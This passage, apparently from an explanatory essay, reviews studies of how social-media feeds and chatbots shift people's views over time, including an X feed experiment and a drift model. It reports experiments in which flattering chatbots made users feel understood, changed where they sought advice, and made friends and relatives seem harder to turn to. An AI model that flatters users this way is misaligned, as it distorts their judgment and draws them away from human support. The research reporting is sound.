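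One result from the X experiment suggests that effects level off. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithmic feed gave much the same answers as people who were already using it before the experiment. For example, the figures were 42.5 and 43.3 percent on policy priorities, and 40.9 and 41.0 percent on Zelensky. If every seven weeks added an equal shift, the long-time users' answers should have shifted much further. The comparison is rough because the two groups originally chose different feeds and differ in age, education and race.

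The results for repeated exposure to flattery are similar. In the three-week study, the shift in where people would turn for advice appeared early and persisted. Of the measures taken after each conversation, only feeling understood by the chatbot kept rising, while mood and certainty stayed flat or declined slightly. After about a dozen sessions, the main differences were around 0.2 standard deviations. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, a single conversation had already produced effects of 0.18 and 0.26 on related questions, which suggests that the effects of separate conversations don't simply add up. But participants could choose among 16 topics, so growing certainty about one might not have shown up in the answers about another, and three weeks is short compared with years of use.

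Competing influences limit drift too. In Curmei and colleagues' equations, a feed that shows the same item forever moves a user's taste all the way to that item. If an equally strong pull draws her taste back toward a baseline, it settles halfway between the two. If that pull is a tenth as strong as the feed's, her taste moves about 91 percent of the way to the item. Friends, other news sources and direct experience could contribute to such a pull if they influence her in a different direction from the feed and she is still exposed to them.

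Influence can also weaken that pull. In that other experiment, 592 participants each had one conversation with either a flattering or a neutral chatbot. Those who talked to the flattering one felt more strongly that they had discussed their problem enough, and expected that getting a friend, partner or relative to understand them would take more effort. On X, people filled their chronological feeds with accounts the algorithm had introduced them to. An opinion that would otherwise fade in a month can last much longer if the person sees a new argument for it every day.
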